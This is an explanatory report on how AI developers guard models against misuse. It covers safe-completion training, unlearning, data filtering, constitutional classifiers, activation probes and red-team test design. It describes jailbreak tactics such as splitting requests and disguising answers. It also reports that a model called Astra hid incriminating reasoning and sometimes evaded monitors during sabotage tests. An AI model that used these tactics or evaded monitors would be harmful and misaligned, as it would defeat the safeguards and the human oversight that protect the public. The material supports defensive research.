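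During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety and multiplies the two scores. Offering safe alternatives and clearly explaining a refusal both count toward helpfulness. The scores below are invented.

| Answer to a question with good and bad uses | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
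| General explanation with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Detailed answer that slightly breaks the policy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The general explanation earns a higher reward than a flat refusal. But the slightly unsafe answer earns the most, because multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores lets extra helpfulness make up for a small breach. Whether this happens in practice depends on how harshly the developer scores borderline answers. Teaching a model to stay just inside a policy also requires the policy to define fairly exactly how much detail is too much.

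To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They gave both models about 9,000 prompts on sensitive topics from ChatGPT users and had another model grade the answers. The model trained on safe completions gave safer answers when the user's purpose was unclear and about equally safe answers when it was plainly malicious. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illicit activities, though the researchers think the additional failures were mostly minor. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings or alternatives where the other model only refused.

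Human reviewers reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two models were equally safe, and the new one scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

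OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with o3 and found a larger improvement. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers on biology, 14.7% could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The models differed in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the training method. Both comparisons used prompts from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, and a determined attacker would try many more approaches.

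Partial answers are most useful in subjects such as biology and computer security, where a general explanation helps a student and gives an attacker little. They are a bad choice where even a partial result does harm, as with sexual images of children. Training on single answers also does little to stop an attacker who combines several safe ones. Later work tries to make firm refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, describes a way of adjusting a model as it answers so that it refuses the same requests but adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

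### Unlearning

A developer that discovers hazardous knowledge in a model after pretraining can try to remove it without starting again. The simplest methods train the model to become worse at predicting the unwanted text. Others alter the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a request. One well-known method, RMU, pushes this activity towards random values when the model reads hazardous text and tries to leave it unchanged for other text. Another, circuit breaking, redirects the activity so that the model can no longer use it in the original way.

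These methods can look very good when judged only by a model's answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions about biological threats, with similarly small effects on general ability. Unlike filtering, it also made it hard for models to answer hazardous questions even when the answer was in the text they had just received. Using both safeguards protected better against several kinds of attack than using either alone.

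But the knowledge is often still in the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they retrained a model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same retraining had no effect on the hazardous knowledge of models trained on filtered data. A business that adapted a model protected by circuit breaking to its own documents might remove the safeguard by accident. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed unlearning. One explanation is that training after pretraining mostly suppresses an ability without removing the underlying knowledge, so further training can restore the ability.

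Teaching the model false information does not seem to be an easy solution. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite their biology texts with errors, then trained on the altered texts. They found no convincing benefit over filtering, and the filtered models often scored higher on the hazardous questions after this training. They suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

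Unlearning is therefore most useful as an extra safeguard for a hosted model, which users cannot freely retrain, or as a stopgap when the developer finds a problem too late to filter the training data. It is weak evidence that an open-weight model lacks a dangerous ability. Unlearning can also damage related knowledge that legitimate users need, so the developer has to test the model on neighbouring subjects too.

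### How well the limits survive retraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers did not consider this a large amount in absolute terms. Someone able to run 100 steps of retraining can probably run several thousand.

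Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues had suggested that getting the text would be the main obstacle. The biology, chemistry and cyber tests and datasets they relied on had cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much such material an attacker would need.

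Maiwald and colleagues then tested filtering in models trained on protein sequences rather than ordinary language. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The largest model became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but almost no worse on other proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses. Retraining on the removed sequences restored the lost performance and cost at most about $80 in computing. The models are specialised, and their training data are much easier to obtain than instructions for making a weapon, but the result shows that filtering gives little protection when the removed data are available.

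Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering over unlearning than O'Brien and colleagues did. They retrained their largest models until they predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. This took 1.5 times as much retraining after document filtering as after unlearning with RMU, and 13 times as much after token removal. The two studies used different subjects, unlearning methods and measures of recovery, so the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may not hold for other models.

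The reason for that advantage is also in dispute. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retrained the models from *Deep Ignorance* and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered ones could disappear or reverse for technical reasons unrelated to the knowledge the models contained. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will resist retraining just because it was never trained on the hazardous data. The retraining runs had fewer than 300 steps, however, so they do not show what would happen over 10,000.

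Suppressing knowledge during pretraining might make it even harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and, at intervals, trained it to become worse at predicting medical text. To match a model trained on unfiltered text on medical articles, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much retraining as one trained only on filtered text. The method also weakened some other knowledge, though they found that this trade-off improved as models grew. These November 2026 results for medical text in a small model may not carry over to weapons knowledge in a large one.

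For now, filtering can stop people who lack the skill, the data or the patience to retrain a model. It is unlikely to stop an organised group that has all three. Filtering protects a hosted model better, because an attacker can't change the weights and would have to supply the missing knowledge in a prompt or through a search tool.

### Lost science and inferred knowledge

Filtering could make a model less useful to scientists who work on defences against disease. The *Deep Ignorance* filter removed, among others, a paper on the role of infections in Crohn's disease and one on patients with hepatitis B. General biology tests would probably not detect a loss of usefulness to researchers who study these illnesses. Even token filtering slightly reduced biology scores in Rathi and Radford's experiment.

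A developer can still give trusted users some of the knowledge removed from a model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest databases of sensitive information that a hosted model could access only for those users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep it in a second version for vetted researchers. Both approaches require deciding whom to trust, and they may exclude scientists at small or little-known institutions.

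*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, raises a political objection. The same filters that remove weapons knowledge can remove historical events or unwelcome opinions, and someone who manipulates public data can influence models that other developers train on it. Developers could partly answer this objection by publishing which topics they filter, how much text they remove and how they check for mistakes, but few do. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reported that OpenAI had disclosed filtering hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of an open-weight model's training data. But in the same article, Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, complained that AI companies reveal almost nothing about their pretraining.

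The other main objection is that capable models may work out the information that the developer removed. Models can learn from little data. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through its English training documents. Models also learn much of the science behind a hazardous task from harmless text, and a model that reasons well might work out the rest.

So far, though, experiments have found that filtering has a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford saw the gap in medical knowledge widen as their models got larger. In the protein experiment, larger models predicted viral mutations better, but from the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, compared with 99% as much on other proteins. General ability did not make up for the missing data, perhaps because many biological facts come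 from experiments and are hard to deduce.

These experiments used models with at most 3 billion parameters, and most of the tests measured how well a model predicted text or sequences. They did not test whether a leading model could work out a missing step by reasoning, or find it by searching and reading papers. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore test both abilities when it evaluates the finished model.

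## Filters around the model

When a jailbreak works, the model writes a harmful answer it should have refused to give. A developer that hosts its model can add classifiers as filters, so that an attacker has to get past both the model's refusals and the classifiers. The developer can also retrain a classifier without changing the main model. However, classifiers require extra computing power and wrongly block some legitimate requests.

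### From a written policy to a classifier

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed published accounts of how to build a classifier. The method starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should block and what it should let through. The list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or scaling up their production. It allows lists of common medicines, facts about household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Without the allowed categories, the classifier would block many more harmless questions.

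The researchers then have a helpful-only model write training examples: requests that cover the whole list, along with harmful and harmless answers. They use another model to remove accidental refusals. They translate and paraphrase the examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and prompt a model to invent new attacks. They also add harmless requests collected from contractors.

Next, they train a language model on the labelled examples until it gives harmful text a high score and harmless text a low one. Larger classifiers, more examples and more kinds of rewriting all improved detection in their experiments. If the policy changes, the developer can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain.

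The developer still has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system blocks. Suppose a pharmacist's question scores 0.3, an engineer's question about a chemical process scores 0.6, and a disguised request for a weapon scores 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the weapon request and the engineer's question, 0.65 blocks only the weapon request, and 0.8 blocks nothing. In practice, the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, so usually no threshold fully separates them. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on overblocking, such as at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations. They then chose the thresholds within those limits that caught the most jailbreaks.

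### What a filter can check

| What the filter checks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Can block before the model does any work | A cover story can hide the purpose |
| The answer alone | Harmful instructions are often plain whatever the request claimed | Disguised wording may make sense only alongside the request |
| Request and answer together | Can connect a disguised answer to the request behind it | Costs more if a larger classifier has to check every answer |
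| The model's written reasoning | May reveal a harmful plan before the answer begins | The reasoning may leave out what matters |
| The model's internal activations | Costs almost nothing | The developer must train a new probe for each model |

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can screen this text even if users never see it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which found large differences between companies' safeguards, recommends screening inputs, reasoning and outputs separately, so that one filter can catch what another misses. But written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than the previous model and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitors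 during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Those tests concerned a model's own misbehaviour, but an attacker could presumably put similar instructions in a jailbreak.

A linear probe multiplies each of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that attackers also find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its final answer. This is plausible, but the post gives no figures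 to support it.

Chat assistants usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that waited for the full answer would make users wait, so developers use streaming classifiers, which update the score as the answer grows and stop the answer if the score crosses the threshold. These classifiers are harder to train because they must score partial answers, but each training label applies to a whole answer. A harmful answer about a toxic chemical may open with the same sentence as an encyclopedia article. If the classifier learns that this sentence is harmful, it will also cut off the encyclopedia article.

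Cunningham and colleagues change the training of their probe in two ways. They average its score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word cannot stop an answer. They also give each position in the text a weight that rises exponentially with its harm score. Training then barely penalizes the probe for scoring a harmless opening as harmless, even if harmful text follows, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless answer. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks in their tests, and the two together worked best.

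A streaming filter cannot take back text the user has already read, and faults in the surrounding software can let even more through. During tests of Anthropic's first classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced this success to an error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Developers therefore need to test the whole system that users will use, including the software that acts on the classifier's score.

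### Anthropic's first generation

Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because someone building a weapon needs correct answers to many questions. In their simple model of such a project, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps has only a 0.6% chance of getting all ten, assuming the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same approach works each time.

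Their prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with one classifier for inputs and one for outputs. About 183 active participants attacked it for an estimated 4,700 hours (90% interval about 3,200 to 7,400), for rewards of up to $15,000. A jailbreak counted as universal if it drew out answers to all ten test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports met that standard. When the researchers required the same level of detail as an unguarded model, the most successful participant got answers to only six questions across all their attempts.

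The prototype showed that classifiers could resist prolonged attacks, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable in a product.

The widely quoted figures for added refusals and computation come from a later version, which used smaller classifiers and guarded only against chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, few enough that chance could explain them. Refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of weapons, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, so the 0.38-point figure applies only to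 guarding against chemical weapons.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version that guarded against chemical weapons. Over a week in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post published alongside the paper. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

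Some things were easier for attackers in the public test than they would be in reality. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although a company can repair a deployed system when it notices an attack. Even so, one version of the filter had survived thousands of hours of testing, and another failed within a week when more people tried to break it.

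### The second generation

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could break a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless to the input classifier, or get the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier could not interpret it. Such tricks often make the model less useful. On a set of difficult science questions, one trick reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. The difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find other tricks that reduce accuracy less.

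The researchers replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. It was better at catching disguised harmful content but used 50% more compute, because a larger classifier had to process the answers. They then added a smaller first check on all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. Since the first check no longer blocked anything by itself, they could make it more sensitive without annoying users.

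In the final system, a linear probe replaced the small first classifier. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to an external classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. The table compares the four designs. In the table, a "serious weakness" means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

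| Design | Filtering cost, first generation = 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

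The clearest improvement is that the filters need less computing than before. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, which is little enough that a developer can screen every conversation.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers attacked the final system for about 1,736 hours, and the one serious weakness took 30 hours to find. One discovery is too few to estimate a precise rate. A rough calculation suggests that a gap at least this large in the final system's favour would appear about 15% of the time even if the first and final designs were equally weak. The designs also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some rounds.

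Universal jailbreaks also became rarer. Four attacks on the rebuilt first generation obtained answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, and one did so against the exchange classifier. No participant in the reward programme did so against either of the later designs. However, outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the version with two external classifiers, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it suggests that a reward programme may fail to attract the most capable attackers.

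Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Compared with the rebuilt first generation in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any. It includes every flagged exchange, so some of the flags may have been correct, and how many depends on how common real misuse is.

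### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 95% of harmful exchanges but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The filter would flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged exchanges would be harmful.

Now the developer adds a slower, more expensive check that examines only the flagged exchanges. It keeps 98% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones.

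| | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cheap filter | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the expensive check | about 93 | about 100 | 48% |

Of the exchanges the first filter flags, the second check misses two harmful ones and clears about 9,900 harmless ones. If the developer blocked on the first filter alone, one user in a thousand would lose an answer, which may be tolerable when the filter is meant to prevent help with mass-casualty weapons. Closing accounts on the first filter alone would be much worse, because about a hundred innocent people would lose their accounts for every attacker who did. Even after the second check, half the closures would be mistakes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that blocks a suspicious request immediately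 but suspends an account only after repeated ones. A person reviews the worst cases before the developer reports anyone to the authorities.

Human review becomes practical only after the second check. At five minutes each, the first filter's alarms would take about 840 hours to read, while the 193 left after the second check would take about 16. If the second check uses 100 times as much computing per exchange as the first, running it only on flagged exchanges adds about 10% to the first filter's computing, whereas running it on every exchange would add 100 times that computing.

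The second check uses more compute, but it cannot catch the five harmful exchanges that the first filter missed because it never sees them. Developers therefore have a reason to set the first filter's threshold low and send much more traffic to the second check. Anthropic's probe sends on about 5.5% of exchanges, or 550,000 out of 10 million. The complete system flags 0.05%, or 5,000. If only 100 of the 10 million were harmful, at most 2% of those flags could be correct.

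A larger share of the same filter's alarms are correct where misuse is more common. With 10,000 harmful exchanges instead of 100, it would raise about 9,500 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so nearly half would be correct. This is a good reason to apply stricter rules to accounts that have already attracted suspicion. It also means that a developer can't assume alarms will be as accurate in use as they were on a test set in which half the requests were harmful. A high catch rate on single requests can also overstate the protection against attackers who keep trying. Attackers with a 5% chance of getting past the filter on each independent try will probably succeed at least once in 20 tries, though they will also set off about 19 alarms.

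### How much another layer adds

The exchanges that reach the second, more compute-intensive classifier are the difficult ones, but the calculation above assumes that it is as accurate on these as on others. If it was trained on the same examples as the first filter, the two may make the same mistakes, and the second will clear fewer false alarms than expected from its general test scores.

The same problem limits how many attacks a stack of safeguards can stop. As in the earlier example, three layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests can together miss anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, depending on how much their errors overlap. Even a small shared weakness can remove most of the benefit. Suppose 5% of harmful requests use a disguise that fools every layer, and each layer independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but just over 5% of harmful requests get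 past all three. That is 50 times as many as with independent errors, and a fourth layer with the same weakness would stop almost none of them.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added on a sample of attacks from their reward programme. With no safeguards, 16% of the attacks obtained a harmful answer. Adding refusal training reduced this to 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier was a substantial gain, but it still missed about a quarter of the successful attacks that reached it, more than the final figure might suggest. Participants had altered many of their questions so much to avoid the safeguards that the questions no longer asked for anything harmful, which probably explains the low starting rate.

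Adding a layer that uses different information seems to help more than adding another layer of the same kind. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-team testing, scores from Anthropic's probe and an external classifier agreed less than scores from two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for the combination using the same attacks they reported results on, which makes it look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. Equal weights did almost as well, so this probably doesn't explain much of the improvement.

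The probe had a higher rate of false alarms on harmless scientific questions. These matter less when an alarm leads to a second check than when it blocks the user.

### The filters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also uses a check that takes little compute followed by one that takes more, but its first check works differently. Cunningham and colleagues report that a fast classifier in OpenAI's biology system decides whether a conversation concerns biology. An attacker therefore has to hide the subject, which is harder than hiding a bad intention. But the classifier will also send many students and doctors to the second check.

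OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6, released in mid-2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes them as a way to detect cyber abuse. According to a summary of the model's documentation by NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, the system pauses an answer if the activations suggest that harmful content is coming. A separate check then determines whether to block the answer or let it continue. A pause only makes a legitimate user wait briefly, so the threshold for pausing can be lower than the threshold for blocking. NeuralTrust also describes a topic classifier for biology and cyber, followed by a model trained to reason about safety.

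OpenAI argues in its system card for Astra that one harmful biology answer slipping past its filters is less worrying because someone pursuing a weapon would probably need repeated help at several steps. Each further question gives the filters another chance to block the person, and OpenAI can ban the account. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis. The argument is weaker if one jailbreak works on every question, or if the attacker is a specialist who needs only one missing detail.

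Google DeepMind was one of the companies that strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, these companies reported measures that included deployment controls and real-time monitoring. This description is too general to compare with Anthropic's designs because it omits what the monitors check and how often they are wrong.

### Why cyber is harder to filter

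A developer can forbid detailed production steps for a nerve agent and inconvenience very few people, but the equivalent rule for cyberattacks would stop much ordinary security work. Defenders search software for flaws, write programs that exploit those flaws to prove they are real, and try to break into their own networks, so they ask for the same help as attackers.

The difference between legitimate and malicious use is often whether the user has permission, which a filter can't determine from the request or the answer. Suppose 1,000 users send identical requests for help testing a server, and ten of them don't have the owner's permission. The filter can either block the 990 defenders along with the ten attackers or let everyone through. A better classifier wouldn't help, because it would receive the same text from every user. The developer needs other evidence, such as proof of who the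 user is or who owns the server, which is why companies offer vetted defenders wider access.

Security questions are also hard to separate from ordinary programming. A biology filter can immediately clear most conversations on a coding service, but a cyber filter has to deal with users who are fixing login pages, reading error reports or updating old software. OpenAI therefore described its aim for GPT-5.6 as making malicious use at scale harder while still allowing day-to-day security work, which is a more modest goal than preventing every harmful answer.

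False alarms are a bigger problem when AI agents do long tasks. If a filter wrongly stops 0.05% of exchanges, a task that needs 200 independent exchanges has about a 10% chance of being interrupted. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious link to security.

Attackers can also divide a task into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI describes this as a central concern for Astra, because users can combine permissible steps across conversations, accounts and products. A filter that blocks requests scoring 0.8 or higher would let through twenty requests that each score 0.2, even if together they amount to an attack.

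A filter that considers a user's requests together could detect attacks better than one that judges each request separately. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and an attacker is twice as likely as any other user to send each request. If each request is independent evidence, ten of them raise the probability that the user is planning an attack to about 1%, and twenty raise it to about 91%. But a security tester might send nearly the same series, which would make each request weaker evidence. If an attacker were only 1.1 times as likely to send each one, twenty requests would raise the probability to about one in 15,000, far too low to justify blocking the user.

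Checking more of a user's history helps most where few legitimate users would make the same combination of requests. It also takes more computing, and the developer must keep and analyse more of its users' conversations. OpenAI limits part of this burden by concentrating on accounts it considers risky. For those accounts, it gives its monitoring systems more context, and Astra refuses a wider range of security requests. An attacker can still start again with a new account, or divide the work among several, so that no single history contains the whole plan.

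## Designing and running a test of safeguards

A developer tests its safeguards by having people and programs attack them. The same safeguards can look strong or weak depending on who attacks them, what the attackers try to obtain and how the developer grades the answers. In February 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a five-step procedure for making and recording these choices. The table illustrates the steps with an invented test of safeguards against chemical weapons.

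| Step | Invented example |
|---|---|
| State the requirement | Safeguards must keep a person with no chemistry training and less than $30,000 from getting usable help with a chemical weapon in under 200 hours of trying |
| Describe the safeguards | Refusal training, two classifiers, identity checks, account bans, daily repair of known jailbreaks |
| Gather evidence | Ten specialists attack the whole system for four weeks. Another team tries to get past the identity checks. An outside firm reviews the grading |
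| Plan reassessment | Repeat the test every three months, and whenever the model, a filter or a way of reaching the model changes |
| Justify that the evidence suffices | A written argument that the results support the 200-hour claim and that it will stay true, with comments from outside reviewers |

Company policies mostly contain rules for users, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks. The institute suggests turning each of these into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing the forbidden thing. The requirement should also name the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions the developer is making. The 200-hour figure in the example is more specific than the institute's wording, but without a figure like that, nobody can tell whether safeguards pass or fail if testers find one jailbreak after a month of work.

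The institute sorts safeguards by what they do. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, are meant to limit misuse by people who already have access. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, are meant to keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards to keep the other two kinds effective. Listing every safeguard makes it easier to notice any that nobody has tested. The procedure does not cover protecting the model from theft.

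Evidence can come from red-teaming, existing collections of harmful requests, or automated attacks. A fixed collection is cheap enough to run every day during development, but it can't adapt when an attack fails, as a person would. The institute also wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's.

Developers should plan the next test before release, because a result can go out of date quickly. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed events that should prompt a new test, including when a developer opens a service that lets customers retrain the model and when outsiders discover new ways around safeguards. The institute released a template of questions with its paper *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* to help developers record all this.

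### What the red team tries to obtain

The red team needs a list of harmful requests, and people who understand the threat should write or review it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that the requests cover each stage of the attack in about the proportions that a real attacker would need. If 40 of 50 requests concern choosing a chemical and two concern producing it, the results will be weak evidence about production, however good they look overall. If an attack could take too many routes to test them all, developers can pick the ones that are easiest or closest to legitimate work. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get it with the rest.

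The requests used in the test should be harmful in substance. "How do I get into my ex-wife's email so I can blackmail her?" could be about recovering a family account if the last five words were removed. A real attacker would leave those words out, so a model that refuses only because of them will do well on the test but stop almost no attackers.

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, tried to avoid this problem in half of their 360 requests. A model wrote 15 candidate requests for each of 30 narrow topics. After several rounds of selection, two outside experts rated whether each remaining request made scientific sense, was harmful beyond ordinary uses and could be made to sound innocent without changing its content. The experts agreed less on chemistry and explosives, where harmful procedures overlap with industrial ones, so the researchers checked that the models refused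 almost all of these requests without a jailbreak. The other 180 requests stated their harmful purpose more openly, and an attack had to do well on the two halves combined.

When a test uses only a few requests, its results depend heavily on which ones happen to be chosen. In the first red-team programme for Anthropic's classifiers, Sharma and colleagues used ten questions. More than 30 reports contained a reasonably detailed answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. Ten questions like the hardest would have made the same classifiers look much stronger. Even with the 72 requests per domain that Timm and colleagues used, an attack with a measured success rate of 75% could have a true rate from about 64% to 84%.

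Some requests are too dangerous to give to a red team, so developers substitute safer ones. NIST warns that a substitute must be at least as easy to achieve as the real harm, including any difficulty the safeguards add. For example, if a developer trains its filter thoroughly on the substitute requests but only lightly on the real ones, the red team will fail where an attacker would succeed.

### Who attacks, and with what

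The threat profile determines what the red team needs. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a developer worried about novices with less than $30,000. They want testers who are better than those novices at getting around safeguards and have at least the same resources, including the internet, other AI models and money to buy jailbreaks. A team usually needs both jailbreaking experts and chemists, because one person may not have both skills.

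A four-week test can't match the effort of an attacker who has six months. NIST advises developers to make up for this gap by giving the red team more access or dividing a hard task into smaller pieces. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, also describes giving the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the team can. For instance, a developer might show testers the classifier's score after each attempt, which would save them many hours of guessing.

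Testers should know at least as much about the system as an attacker could learn. If the developer plans to publish a description of its filters on release day, the red team needs it beforehand. NIST asks developers to record anything they withhold from testers. It also suggests finding the lowest level of access at which the red team succeeds, from an ordinary account up to the model's code and weights. If testers succeed only with privileged access, the developer has learned something about the design but has not shown that an ordinary user could do the same.

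Pay affects how hard testers look for ways around the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues would give contractors a wage plus a bonus for success and drop those who do much worse than the rest. They would also exclude anyone who owns shares in the company, since a successful attack might delay a product and cost that person money.

Sharma and colleagues paid participants $95,000 in total, or roughly $20 for each of the estimated 4,700 hours, which is little for skilled security work. Many participants presumably joined out of interest or for the chance of a large prize, but low pay may be part of the reason the most capable attackers stayed away from such programmes. The researchers also paid as soon as an answer had half as much detail as an unguarded model's answer, so participants had less reason to keep looking for a stronger attack.

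Independence also matters because the people who built a filter will probably miss the same attacks when testing it as when building it. Google DeepMind's paper therefore recommends testing by a separate internal team or outside partners. Outsiders need legal protection, because attacking the model usually breaks its terms of service. NIST suggests waiving those terms and any legal liability. Researchers whom the company hasn't hired face this problem too. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about the jailbreaks they find.

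### The system under test

The red team should attack the product that users will get, with the same model, filters, thresholds and surrounding software. Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they spend more effort on reasoning, so they ran most models at or near the highest reasoning setting. That makes a successful attack more convincing, but a developer that wants to claim its product is safe should also test the weakest setting a user can choose.

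Account bans are hard to include in a test because testers whose accounts keep getting closed spend their time opening new ones instead of looking for jailbreaks, which makes the results erratic. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest leaving accounts open, telling testers when they would have been banned, and adding a time penalty. Another team measures how long a banned user would need to get past the identity checks.

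Suppose a tester needs 40 hours to get ten answers and would have lost six accounts to bans. If each new account takes five hours to obtain, the ten answers would take an attacker 70 hours. Experts have to estimate how long it takes to obtain an account illegally, such as with a stolen identity, because testers can't try it. Adding hours is also a crude way to represent a ban. An attacker who can buy accounts in bulk may lose almost no time, while one who fears that the company will call the police may give up after the first ban.

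Daily repairs are similarly hard to test. A tester with a working jailbreak might get every answer in one afternoon, before the developer can repair anything, whereas a person making a weapon would need the answers over weeks, as the laboratory work progressed. Clymer and colleagues would therefore run the repair every 24 hours, or sooner if the tester has already received as many answers as an attacker could use in a day (three in their example). During the test, the developer should repair only the jailbreaks it would notice in real use, so an attack that sets off no alarm should keep working.

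### Grading the answers

An answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker, so most large tests grade answers with a rubric, a list of points that a useful answer should contain. Sharma and colleagues first had a helpful-only model answer each question. Another model drew up the rubric from those answers, and a grader counted how many of its points appeared in each answer a tester submitted. If the helpful-only model's answers contained ten points on average, an answer with five met the researchers' half-detail standard for payment.

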